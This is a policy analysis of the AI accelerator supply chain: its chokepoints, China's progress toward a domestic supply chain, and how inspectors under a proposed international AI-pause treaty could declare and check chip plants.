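Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan lead the market for deposition and etching tools. Another American company, KLA, leads in inspection. For some jobs there is only one supplier. Lasertec, in Japan, is the only commercial source of machines that inspect EUV masks with EUV light. But plants that make memory, sensors or car chips buy similar tools, so tracking all the tools would be a far bigger task than tracking EUV machines. Buyers can also get older tools second-hand.

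The leading chipmakers produce most of their own advanced photomasks, and a few Japanese companies dominate the most advanced photoresists. During a dispute in 2019, Japan tightened controls on exports of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and a plastic film to South Korea, which depended heavily on Japanese suppliers. Korean chipmakers kept their fabs running by using their stocks, buying resist from a Japanese-owned plant in Belgium and developing local sources of hydrogen fluoride. Japan had not imposed a complete embargo, so the case does not prove that one would fail, but it suggests that restricting materials is a weak way to put pressure on chipmakers.

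Three firms, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, sell most of the software that engineers use to design advanced chips. Writing an equivalent would take years. But outsiders can hardly observe use of the software, and a project that already has a finished design needs little of it.

### Ranking the steps

The steps below are ranked by how useful they are for controlling accelerators. The times are rough judgements of how long a capable, well-funded newcomer would need to master each step without help from existing suppliers.

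| Rank | Step | Main suppliers | Best substitute | Time to copy | Ease of observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EUV machines and optics | ASML; Zeiss for the optics | Repeated printing with DUV | Over 10 years | High: dozens of very large machines a year |
| 2 | HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | Slower memory, or memory on the processor | 5 years or more; less for a DRAM maker | Medium: few buyers, but lines can switch to DRAM |
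| 3 | Logic at 5 nm and below | TSMC about 90%; Samsung, Intel | Older nodes | 5–10 years or more | High for plants, low for products |
| 4 | Advanced packaging | TSMC; Intel and others far behind | Intel's EMIB, outside packagers | 2–4 years | Medium: smaller plants, unpublished capacity |
| 5 | Deposition, etching and inspection tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, KLA | Older and second-hand tools | 5–10 years | Low: many tools, many legitimate buyers |
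| 6 | Photomasks, resists and gases | Chipmakers' own mask shops; mainly Japanese firms for resists | Stockpiles, other suppliers | 2–5 years | Low |
| 7 | Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Existing copies, finished designs | 5 years or more | Very low |

The order of HBM and leading-edge logic is debatable, because TSMC is more dominant than any memory company. HBM ranks higher here because a project that falls back on 7 nm-class processors still needs fast memory, and because restricting HBM would harm phone and computer makers much less than restricting leading-edge logic would.

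### Why so few firms remain

Cost is part of the reason so few firms can perform these steps. A new fab takes years to build, and demand may have collapsed by the time it opens. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how this cycle bankrupted one memory maker after another. The number of significant memory producers fell from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. In logic chips, the cost of each new node forced companies out. GlobalFoundries, once among the leaders, abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018 because it could not justify the expense.

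TSMC is far ahead of Samsung and Intel, even though both also buy EUV machines from ASML and have decades of experience and large budgets. Much of its advantage is practical knowledge, built up over many production runs, of how to adjust hundreds of steps so that enough dies work. Engineers hold a good deal of this knowledge in their heads. When TSMC built its first fab in Arizona, it was copying its own process with the full cooperation of its suppliers, yet it had to send experienced technicians from Taiwan and still postponed production by about a year for lack of skilled workers.

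Suppliers and customers have also developed the technology together. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy a combined 23% of ASML and pay for part of its research, including on EUV. HBM needs similar cooperation, because the memory maker has to convince the accelerator's designer that the stack will work with the processor. The delay to SK Hynix's HBM4 shows that even the most experienced supplier can have trouble doing this. A newcomer would have to build these relationships as well as a factory, and an established supplier has little reason to help a competitor of its best customers.

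The current shortage suggests that money alone does not add capacity quickly. According to Epoch AI, customers have reportedly offered to finance new production lines for SK Hynix and to pay for its EUV machines. Yet SK Hynix's chief executive has warned that the memory shortage could last until 2030. CNAS reports that customers had reserved the entire output of TSMC's fourth Arizona fab before construction began.

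Technical difficulty explains only part of the shortage. CNAS also reports that TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022 because they feared that demand would not last. TSMC's chief executive said he was "very nervous" about it. A government that wanted accelerators for strategic reasons would not share that fear. A determined state could therefore expand a process it had already mastered faster than the shortage suggests, but the shortage is weaker evidence about a state that had yet to master one.

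### From concentrated to governable

*How to Catch a GPU* assesses only whether controls are technically feasible and leaves out the considerable legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. The firms at the top of the ranking are based in the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, the United States and Taiwan, and any of these governments could refuse the controls. Taiwan is especially awkward because China claims it as its territory and most states do not recognise it. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would have to give inspectors access to TSMC's plants without settling that dispute.

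The suppliers would also have a lot to lose. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are now the three most valuable companies in Asia apart from state-owned ones, according to Epoch AI. TSMC (2026) reported revenue of $40.2 billion and a gross margin of 67.7% for the second quarter. If accelerator production stopped, TSMC could sell many of its logic wafers to makers of phones and computers, although probably at lower prices. The memory makers would find this harder because AI now accounts for most DRAM demand. South Korea might therefore be more reluctant than Taiwan to accept a halt.

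One reply is that a halt does not need every supplier's consent. An accelerator needs a processor, memory and packaging, so governments that fully controlled any one of these could limit how many accelerators are made. If South Korea and the United States both restricted HBM, TSMC could keep making processors but would have very little suitable memory to pair with them. This reasoning works well for stopping production but less well for monitoring it, because monitoring requires access to the plants. It also assumes that the target cannot retaliate. A government that tried to force Taiwan to comply would risk its own supply of phone and computer chips.

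How quickly such pressure works depends on whether the supplier sells machines or parts. An EUV machine can print wafers for many years, so a ban on new ones mainly prevents new plants, though a lack of spare parts and servicing would eventually affect existing machines too. Every accelerator needs new HBM, which goes into the package about eight weeks before the finished product ships, so cutting off the memory could stop production within months unless someone had stockpiled it.

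That is a big proviso, because a buyer that sees a restriction coming can accumulate a lot of memory, and treaty negotiations would give everyone plenty of warning. Epoch AI reports that Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, for about $1.4 billion, before new American export controls closed off most of the trade. At five working stacks each, as in an H100, that would be enough for 1.4 million accelerators, or almost four years of output from the small 5 nm-class plant. However, the price of about $200 a stack suggests that much of this memory was older and slower than the H100's.

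Market shares can also be misleading, because governments could control 99% of the markets for 5 nm-family wafers and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and still leave enough for a forbidden project. Epoch AI estimates that the world's fabs made about 640,000 wafers on 5 nm-family processes in the last quarter of 2025. The example plant would process 3,000 in a quarter, or less than 0.5% of that. At $200 a stack, its memory would cost about $90 million a quarter, or 0.8% of the HBM market. Auditors could try to account for every stack because only three companies make the memory, whereas they would have no realistic chance of finding a discrepancy that small among 300 companies.

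#### Older nodes

TSMC's 90% share applies to 5 nm and below. Nvidia's own earlier products show that useful accelerators do not require such a recent process.

| Process | Example | 16-bit speed, H100 = 1 | Firms with a process of this class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm-class | H100 (2022) | 1 | TSMC, Samsung, Intel |
| 7 nm-class | A100 (2020) | 0.32 | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SMIC |
| 12–16 nm-class | V100 (2017) | 0.13 | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SMIC, GlobalFoundries, UMC |

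OpenAI trained GPT-3, its leading language model of 2020, on V100s. Running at half their full speed, 10,000 V100s would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty in under three weeks, but would need about five years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Under a limit as strict as 10²⁴ FLOP, governments would have to watch at least six chipmakers, and controlling EUV would not be enough.

Older processors such as the A100 and V100 also used HBM and advanced packaging, so the chokepoints in memory and packaging apply to chips from older fabs too. This control works as long as the same few firms perform those steps. It weakens as packaging spreads to more companies, and it would fail for a country that could make its own HBM, as China is trying to do. Chips like Groq's, which don't use HBM, are another gap, though so far a small one for training.

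#### New plants and new firms

Governments in the United States, Japan and Europe have subsidised new fabs to reduce their dependence on Taiwan. TSMC's first Arizona fab already makes 4 nm chips, and the company plans five more fabs there as part of a $165 billion investment, according to CNAS. It has also expanded into Japan and Germany, at older nodes. Inspectors would have more sites to visit but would still deal with one company, with a common set of records and procedures.

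A plant's location affects which government could seize it. If the United States left a treaty, it could order TSMC's Arizona fabs and their trained staff to make accelerators, because they are on American soil. Those fabs would still depend on Dutch machines and, for now, on packaging in Taiwan, but the United States also has Micron for memory and Intel for packaging. The country would be much closer to having a complete supply chain of its own, even though the number of suppliers worldwide would not have changed.

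New competitors may also appear. Rapidus, which the Japanese government backs, aims to mass-produce 2 nm chips from 2027, and Elon Musk plans to build his own fabs under the name Terafab. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, describes TSMC as increasingly open about the bargaining power its lead gives it, which gives customers a good reason to support an alternative. Most new entrants will probably struggle, since even Samsung and Intel, which have far more experience, have fallen far behind TSMC. A pause would reduce demand for accelerators and so remove much of the commercial reason to try, but a government that expected the treaty to collapse would still want its own supplier for strategic reasons.

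## China's separate supply chain

The firms that dominate these steps are all based outside mainland China. Since 2022 the United States and its allies have used that advantage to keep the best AI chips, memory and chipmaking machines from Chinese buyers. Chinese companies have responded by trying to master every step themselves, and they already produce hundreds of thousands of accelerators a year. The claim that a few suppliers control production is therefore hardest to defend in China's case.

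It is easy to confuse how far each Chinese effort has got. A prototype shows only that a machine can work. A tool in trial runs test wafers inside a fab, where engineers measure its errors and breakdowns. A tool is in volume use when fabs rely on it for chips they sell. By these standards, progress in late 2026 is very uneven:

| Product | Furthest stage in China | What Chinese firms still need from abroad |
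|---|---|---|
| 7 nm-class processors | Volume production | ASML's machines, with parts and servicing |
| Etching and deposition tools | Volume use | Some subsystems |
| HBM3E memory | Samples and small batches | Foreign stacks to fill the gap, Japanese tools |
| Immersion DUV machines | Trial, with a first small production run | Photoresist, and Zeiss lenses in at least one machine |
| EUV machines | Prototype | Optics, masks and much else |

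### SMIC's processes, capacity and yield

Two SMIC fabs in Shanghai make most of China's advanced processors. They have no EUV machines, so they print the finest layers in several passes on ASML's immersion DUV machines. Paul Triolo's *Innovation under Pressure* (American Affairs, 2026), which relies heavily on unnamed industry sources, estimates that SMIC has enough of these machines for about 70,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below. New capacity at Hua Hong and Huawei could bring the national total close to 100,000 by the end of 2026. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) forecast 60,000 wafers a month for SMIC in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this forecast conservative. Even 60,000 is nearly a fifth of what TSMC shipped each month at 3 nm and 5 nm in late 2025, although a SMIC wafer provides much less computing power.

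SMIC's newest process, N+3, makes the Kirin 9030 processor for Huawei's phones. Some people have called it a 5 nm process, but *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) puts it in the 7 nm class, with denser circuits than before but much lower energy efficiency than foreign rivals. *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (TechInsights, 2026), based on a dissection of the Kirin chip, accepts that N+3 works for phones but predicts that yields would be too low for data-centre chips.

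Yield on large dies is also the least certain number. American Affairs cites reports that fewer than ten of the roughly sixty dies on a wafer of Huawei's Ascend accelerators work, a yield of 15% at best. Elsewhere, it assumes thirty good dies per wafer to estimate how many AI chips China could make. If SMIC gave 20,000 wafers a month to the Ascend 910C, which contains two processor dies, it could supply about 1.1 million accelerators a year with nine good dies per wafer, or 3.6 million with thirty.

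SMIC also has to divide its capacity among many customers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider this a more immediate problem for Chinese AI companies than chip design. But SMIC could quickly reallocate that capacity. Patel and colleagues point out that other Chinese phone companies can still order processors from TSMC, so Huawei could make fewer phone chips and use the wafers for accelerators. A government that wanted more accelerators quickly could order SMIC to make that switch. For a treaty, SMIC's total capacity therefore matters more than its current output of AI chips.

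### Huawei's output and the shortage of memory

Estimates of China's accelerator output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the US Department of Commerce expected 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000 from that company alone. Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 Huawei Ascend chips, up from 507,000 in 2024. TSMC made many of the processor dies for Huawei in breach of export controls, so even an accurate total would overstate what China could make on its own.

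Patel and colleagues argued that memory would soon limit production more than processors would. By their count, Chinese buyers had acquired 13 million HBM stacks, mostly from Samsung, which is enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs with eight stacks each. They expected Huawei to run short of HBM by the end of 2025, and CXMT, China's biggest memory maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators.

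The predicted shortage has occurred. According to *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), a summary of Reuters reporting from late October, Chinese designers cannot get enough advanced memory to raise their output. Some buy it through unofficial channels at several times the usual price. Huawei and three other designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% in September.

CXMT plans to begin limited production of HBM3E by the end of December, even though only 20% to 30% of its chips are usable. At SK Hynix, around 70% are usable, so CXMT has to make 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips for each good one. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E also performed more like the older HBM3.

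These yields are poor, but CXMT has moved faster than a sympathetic observer expected. In February, an article in American Affairs predicted that CXMT would spend 2026 mostly on HBM2 and HBM2E, with a little HBM3. By August it was making small quantities of HBM3E, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*.

CXMT also has the capacity and revenue to absorb a lot of waste. Patel and colleagues expected it to have capacity for 300,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, several times SMIC's advanced capacity. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), about seven times the figure a year earlier, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. High prices for ordinary memory give CXMT the money to develop HBM, but also a good commercial reason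 to keep its lines on ordinary memory. The Chinese government could still direct CXMT to make HBM if it wanted accelerators badly enough.

Other Chinese firms are much further behind in HBM. YMTC, which makes flash memory for storage, plans to enter the DRAM market. SwaySure, which is linked to Huawei, has published little about its products. American Affairs describes CXMT as the only mainland firm with a well-documented path to large-scale production.

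Even the output in the pessimistic forecast for 2026 would be a serious concern during a pause. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, so 250,000 of them would equal about 150,000 H100s. At half speed, as assumed in the earlier examples, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under four hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 15 days.

### Packaging, other tools and stockpiles

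Packaging is a smaller obstacle. Chinese assembly companies such as JCET and Tongfu are adding capacity to stack memory dies and connect them vertically, and CXMT planned to open an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai in late 2026. American controls cover some of the best machines for bonding the stacks, but Patel and colleagues think older machines can do the same work more slowly at little extra cost.

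Chinese toolmakers have advanced furthest in etching and deposition. American Affairs reports that AMEC had installed more than 5,000 etching chambers by the end of 2024 and Naura 3,000. YMTC runs one production line entirely on Chinese tools. Officials have told companies informally that domestic tools should make up half the equipment in new capacity, though they make exceptions for advanced nodes. Toolmakers gain most of their experience in memory plants, where the work is somewhat easier, and then have to apply it to making processors.

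Several other inputs still come from abroad. Chinese designers at the most advanced nodes mostly use American and German software, which Huawei's design arm can apparently get through a secondary market. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for immersion DUV photoresist, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). A domestic machine would therefore still depend on imported photoresist.

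Stockpiles make these dependencies less urgent. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, and CXMT bought several years' worth of tools that year because it expected sanctions. Patel and colleagues say this stockpiling is possible because Washington signals controls in advance, and Japan and the Netherlands often follow months later or never. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, adds that the rules barred only particular Chinese companies from buying some advanced DUV machines, so others could buy them freely.

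Stockpiled tools last longer than stockpiled memory, but a fab without domestic suppliers of spare parts would eventually have to take parts from its other machines.

### The domestic immersion DUV machines

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started manufacturing immersion DUV machines. Reuters identified the company two days later as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The plan was to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT among the first customers, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026).

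The term "mass production" overstates an output of five machines. In *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, Li (2026) describes the change more modestly as a move towards limited commercial deployment. Reuters' own source said that the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan analysts argued that the real test was "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs". Overlay is how accurately a machine aligns each new pattern with the ones below.

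Huawei is investing in lithography suppliers across China and persuading fabs to try their machines, according to a September Financial Times report summarized in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). SMIC and Huawei are both testing a machine that the Shanghai firm Yuliangsheng helped develop. The machine is probably closely related to Aishengna's, because Aishengna has absorbed staff from Yuliangsheng and the two companies share an address.

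Stanciuc reports that the projection lenses in Yuliangsheng's machine come from Zeiss, although Zeiss says that ASML is its only customer for lithography optics. If Zeiss is right, the lenses must have come from ASML equipment or through an intermediary, and neither source could easily supply a growing production line. It is unclear whether the machines that Aishengna is building for customers have the same lenses. If they do, China has assembled its own machine but has not yet replaced one of the hardest parts.

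The project also needs more time before it can help produce AI chips. According to American Affairs, the machine on trial at SMIC is probably aimed at 28 nm chips for now, since SMIC has enough ASML machines for its 7 nm lines. SMEE, an older Chinese lithography company, was supposed to finish a 28 nm machine in late 2022 but delivered the first one about three years late.

Five machines would barely affect ASML's sales but could be enough for a small plant. A 7 nm-class process without EUV needs roughly 40 immersion exposures per wafer. If each machine printed 50 wafers an hour, about a sixth the speed of ASML's best, and ran half the time, five could process about 2,300 wafers a month. That is more than twice the capacity of the small 7 nm-class plant in the earlier example. This assumes the machines can align those exposures accurately enough, which nobody has publicly demonstrated.

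### The EUV prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine. Former ASML engineers helped reverse-engineer the technology, and the team reused parts from older ASML machines. The prototype produces its light from tin, as ASML's machines do. It was not ready to make finished wafers, and in July 2026 Reuters still described it as years from production.

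Besides a light source, the team needs mirrors to replace the lenses of a DUV machine, which are useless for EUV, and a way to keep the source's tin from contaminating those mirrors. A DUV machine can still supply other parts, such as its wafer-handling system and precision stages. A fab would also need suitable photoresists, nearly flawless masks and machines to write the masks. American Affairs finds no Chinese supplier of these machines comparable to the leading firms, IMS in Austria and NuFlare in Japan.

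Reuters' account suggests that production will not begin before 2030. In the most optimistic scenario in an American Affairs analysis, however, Huawei and its partners could make limited quantities of chips below 5 nm in 2027. The analysis itself calls this scenario speculative. It depends on unverified accounts from industry observers that the toolmaker SiCarrier has had a prototype since early 2025 and is building a full production process around it.

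Earlier rumours are a reason for caution. In March 2025, Chinese media claimed that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source confirmed this, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* in Tom's Hardware. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that claims of Chinese 5 nm chips have also circulated for years and proved false. But secrecy would make public proof scarce even if the project were going well.

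### Falling behind or breaking free

McGuire argues that China is far behind and that the gap is growing. The best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and the companies' published plans implied a seventeenfold gap by the second half of 2027. Even on McGuire's generous assumption that Huawei makes 800,000 accelerators in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, the total computing power of its output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Under the less generous assumptions, it would fall to 1%.

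American Affairs argues that export controls have sped up the development of the second supply chain they were meant to prevent. Before October 2022, Chinese fabs were reluctant to risk their yields on inferior domestic tools. Once the fabs could no longer count on American tools, they had to give Chinese toolmakers orders, production data and years of practice. American Affairs expects that by 2028 every new Chinese fab will be able to run with half its tools made in China.

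One objection is that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the controls, since its Made in China 2025 plan dates from 2015. According to the analysis, chips were an exception because government targets could not make fabs choose worse tools when better ones were available. This seems plausible for etching and deposition, where Chinese firms took over orders that American suppliers had lost. It is less persuasive for lithography, where ASML still earned about 16% of its net sales in China in the first half of 2026.

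The two sides also disagree about why Huawei's plans for 2026 included accelerators with less processing power than the 910C. McGuire sees this as a sign that SMIC cannot make powerful chips in quantity, and suspects that few or none of the 910C's dies came from SMIC. American Affairs describes a deliberate compromise, in which a smaller die improves yield and Huawei makes up some of the lost speed with more memory and faster connections between chips. Both explanations depend on SMIC having poor yields on large dies, but they differ on whether Huawei can work around the problem.

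Much of the disagreement comes from conflating China's share of the world's new computing power with its dependence on foreign suppliers. Both can shrink at the same time. McGuire makes a strong case about share, which matters most in a commercial or military race. Governments trying to enforce a pause need to know how many accelerators China could make without foreign help, which a comparison with Nvidia does not show. On that question, the evidence supports McGuire on lithography and memory in 2026, and American Affairs on the direction of change.

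### How long the dependence could last

AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, from June 2026, expects the dependence to last well into the 2030s. Using ASML's history as a guide, it expects China to produce immersion DUV machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s and EUV machines in the late 2030s. It stresses that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. James expects the first viable Chinese machine capable of 7 nm in 2038. By contrast, American Affairs thought China could mass-produce its own DUV machines by mid-to-late 2027 if they proved reliable.

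The July reports do not refute the longer forecasts, because a handful of machines is not commercial production. But ASML's history may be a poor guide to how long a follower will need if it knows which methods work, can hire experienced engineers and has old machines to study. Those advantages help less with reliability, which engineers improve by running machines in real fabs for years.

The most direct evidence on whether China's dependence will last would be a teardown that found SMIC's dies and CXMT's memory in a recent Ascend accelerator sold in large numbers. Huawei's next generation offers an early test. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reported in September that Huawei expected the Ascend 960DT to be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. The case for lasting dependence will be much weaker if Huawei can ship hundreds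 of thousands that year with domestic memory, but a launch with only a few thousand available would support it.

CXMT's yield is another indicator. A rise from 20–30% to around 50% within a year would suggest that the company is learning in much the same way as its rivals did, whereas a yield stuck near 25% would suggest that it lacks a tool or skill for which it has no easy substitute. For lithography, whether SMIC uses the machines on the finest layers of chips it sells, and whether the lenses are Chinese, matters more than the number of machines delivered.

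A fall in ASML's sales is harder to interpret, because it could mean that Chinese fabs trust domestic machines or only that they have stockpiled enough foreign ones. The effects of a ban on servicing would be more informative. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban the sale and servicing of immersion DUV machines for five Chinese companies, including SMIC, Huawei and CXMT, and give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. Tom's Hardware reports that every advanced Chinese chip comes from ASML machines already installed in the country. If SMIC's output held steady for several years after such a ban, its dependence on ASML would be much weaker than most people believe.

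### An agreement with China and a coalition without it

An agreement that included China would need declarations from two supply chains. The Chinese declarations would cover the fabs of SMIC, Hua Hong and Huawei, as well as CXMT's memory plants and the companies that package accelerators. They should also cover lithography companies such as Aishengna, since their machines could equip new fabs.

China's supply chain is also concentrated, which makes the problem more manageable. Fifteen chip designers compete for SMIC's capacity, and only CXMT is close to making HBM in quantity. Few firms can make accelerators even when China is included, but not all of them answer to Washington's allies.

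Reliable information would be harder to get. SMIC publishes quarterly results, but Huawei is a private company and Aishengna does not have a website. China's semiconductor industry association advised its members in 2024 to be careful when talking to foreigners. The commerce ministry later put TechInsights on its list of unreliable entities for reporting on Huawei's chips.

Chinese-made machines would make China's declarations harder to check. Inspectors can compare a Chinese list of imported machines with ASML's records of what it sold and where it services them, but they would have no independent record of machines that Aishengna sold to a Chinese fab. If an agreement were reached while only a few such machines existed, inspectors could count them all from the start. By the mid-2030s, they might have to reconstruct a decade of production from Chinese records alone.

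A coalition without China could refuse to supply machines, parts, photoresist and memory. This would slow the growth of Chinese output but would not stop production on the machines already in Chinese fabs. It would also give Chinese companies an even stronger reason to replace foreign suppliers. According to the American Affairs analysis, Chinese industry figures said that American controls "are helping China achieve its industrial policy goals". The coalition would lose influence as Chinese companies replaced its suppliers, which might be acceptable for a pause of two or three years but is a poor plan for one meant to last decades.

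If the AI Futures Project is right, the coalition would have about ten years before China could equip fabs without ASML. On the faster timetable, the coalition's control over 7 nm-class production could begin to fail before 2030. In either case, the coalition would not control China's present output. The 150,000 H100-equivalents in the pessimistic forecast for 2026 could reach even the loosest proposed training limit, 10²⁷ FLOP, in about five months.

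## Declared plants and how they would be checked

An agreement that covered both supply chains would begin with a list of plants. Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues applies to facilities "producing or potentially producing" AI chips. It leaves the definitions of these chips and facilities, and the monitoring methods, to an annex. Whoever wrote the annex would have to decide, for example, whether a phone-chip line belongs on the list. Such decisions would determine how many plants inspectors had to visit.

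### Which chips count

The draft defines AI chips as specialised circuits designed mainly for AI, such as graphics processors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. For data centres, they avoid the problem by setting a threshold on combined computing power, so any group of chips faster than 16 H100s needs monitoring, whatever the manufacturer calls them. Inspectors at a plant need a rule that applies to individual chips, because they see wafers and single chips instead of clusters.

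The table below applies four possible rules to five real products. The node limit, 28 nm, is where the draft's wider category of "advanced" chips begins. The speed limit comes from the American export rules of October 2023, which multiply a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is processing. An H100 scores 15,824 by this measure. The die size limit is an arbitrary value between the die sizes of a phone processor and an H100.

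| Product | 28 nm or newer | Score over 2,400 | Has HBM | Die over 400 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor on a 5 nm process | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nvidia H20, an accelerator for the Chinese market | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI300X, an accelerator | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Groq's first accelerator | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

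The node rule covers every accelerator, but also the processor in every recent phone. The other three rules each miss at least one accelerator. AMD's MI300X is faster than an H100, but its computing circuits are spread over eight dies, each about as big as a phone processor. Nvidia designed the H20 to score 2,368, just under the limit, and gave it 96 gigabytes of HBM, more than the H100 has. Nvidia responded similarly to the first export rules in 2022, slowing the links between its chips so that the chips were legal to sell.

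A rule for any chip that has HBM or scores over 2,400 would cover all three accelerators but not the phone processor. It would also cover the gaming card, which is about a third as fast as an H100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that people could pool such cards for training, as cryptocurrency miners pooled them for mining, though it says whistleblowers or spies would probably notice. On a strict reading, Article VI would require owners to install every new graphics processor in a declared data centre, which would end PC gaming. That cannot be the intention, because the draft elsewhere allows small numbers of chips to go unmonitored.

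One compromise would be to let people buy gaming cards freely if the cards slowed down when used for training. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites a precedent in Nvidia cards that could recognise and restrict mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The precedent is not encouraging, because Nvidia mistakenly released a driver that removed the restriction, and miners later defeated it completely.

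Chip designers will keep finding gaps in any definition of an AI chip, so it matters how quickly the definition can be amended. The draft lets the head of the treaty's technical body change the training limits or the permitted cluster size immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days. The head cannot change the chip definition this way, so Washington or Beijing could veto a change to it while a new design went into production.

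### Which plants count

A rule for plants has to depend on what a plant could make. A 5 nm phone-chip line can switch to accelerators within months once it has new masks. If the list of declared plants included only those that already made accelerators, a state could keep a large reserve of capacity outside it. Phone-chip lines therefore belong on the list even though their products are exempt.

Exempting small research lines would be risky. A line that started 300 wafers a month could, at a yield of 50%, make 9,000 dies a month the size of the H100's. Packaged with memory, these dies could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days. Most research lines would have much lower yields on such large dies, but even at 5% the same computation would take less than a month.

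Memory and packaging plants need rules based on their equipment. Some DRAM plants could switch to making HBM, but declaring every DRAM plant would add many sites of little interest. An annex could instead cover any memory plant with machines for thinning, stacking and vertically connecting dies. It could also cover packaging plants that can mount several dies on a finely wired base, but not those that only put single chips in cases.

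Inspectors could check some of these plants more closely than others. The OPCW, which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, sorts chemicals into three schedules by the threat they pose and inspects the more dangerous ones more intensively. Wasil and colleagues describe a typical visit as a tour, an agreed inspection plan, a physical inspection and a review of the plant's records. A chip agreement could similarly place permanent monitors at plants that make HBM or package accelerators, send inspectors regularly to advanced phone-chip lines, and rely only on declarations and occasional visits for plants with older processes.

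The list of declared plants would be fairly short. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts fewer than 20 fabs that make cutting-edge AI chips. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 weapons production facilities, according to Scher and colleagues, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors over 700 nuclear facilities. Memory plants, packaging halls and Chinese fabs would lengthen the chip list, but it would probably still be shorter than the IAEA's. A plant would be removed from the chip list only after the technical body had overseen its closure or conversion.

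### The building and its machines

Inspectors would start by comparing the declaration with the building. They would record each lithography machine by serial number and mark every exit and loading dock on a plan. The IAEA checks the layout of nuclear facilities in much the same way and publishes guidelines for designing facilities that are easy to inspect.

Wasil and colleagues suggest using the floor area and the number of lithography machines to estimate a plant's maximum output. If a 5 nm-class wafer needs 14 EUV exposures, and a machine prints 160 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time, each machine can support about 5,800 wafer starts a month. A plant with ten machines could then start at most about 58,000 wafers a month.

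A survey of the building would expose a plant that declared far less capacity than it had, but not a small diversion, because the 1,000 wafers a month in the earlier example would take up only about a sixth of one machine's time. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives two examples of rules that fab inspections could enforce: a maximum number of chips and a list of authorised designs. A survey helps only with the first, because it doesn't reveal what the wafers contain.

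### Wafers and photomasks

Counting wafers is easy in a modern fab. They travel in sealed carriers of 25, usually on overhead rails, and the plant's software logs each step. Inspectors could place their own counters where carriers enter and leave, and compare the totals with purchases of blank wafers. Breakages and test wafers would make the comparison inexact, but it would give a reasonable estimate of how many wafers the plant processed.

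Inspectors could keep a register of photomasks to find out which chips a plant is making. Each mask would have an identity linked to an approved design, and the lithography machines' logs would show which masks the plant had used. The register would have to cover mask shops and classify the whole die instead of the product sold, because the masks for a permitted chip and a forbidden one could be identical. Nvidia, for example, made the H20 from the H100's die with much of it switched off.

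A plant could falsify its logs, so inspectors would also need to look at some wafers. Wasil and colleagues propose taking samples midway through production, when less of the wiring covers the transistors. Samples would also show whether chips had any tracking or reporting circuits that the agreement required. If a fraction p of a plant's wafers are forbidden and inspectors choose n at random, their chance of finding at least one is:

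chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

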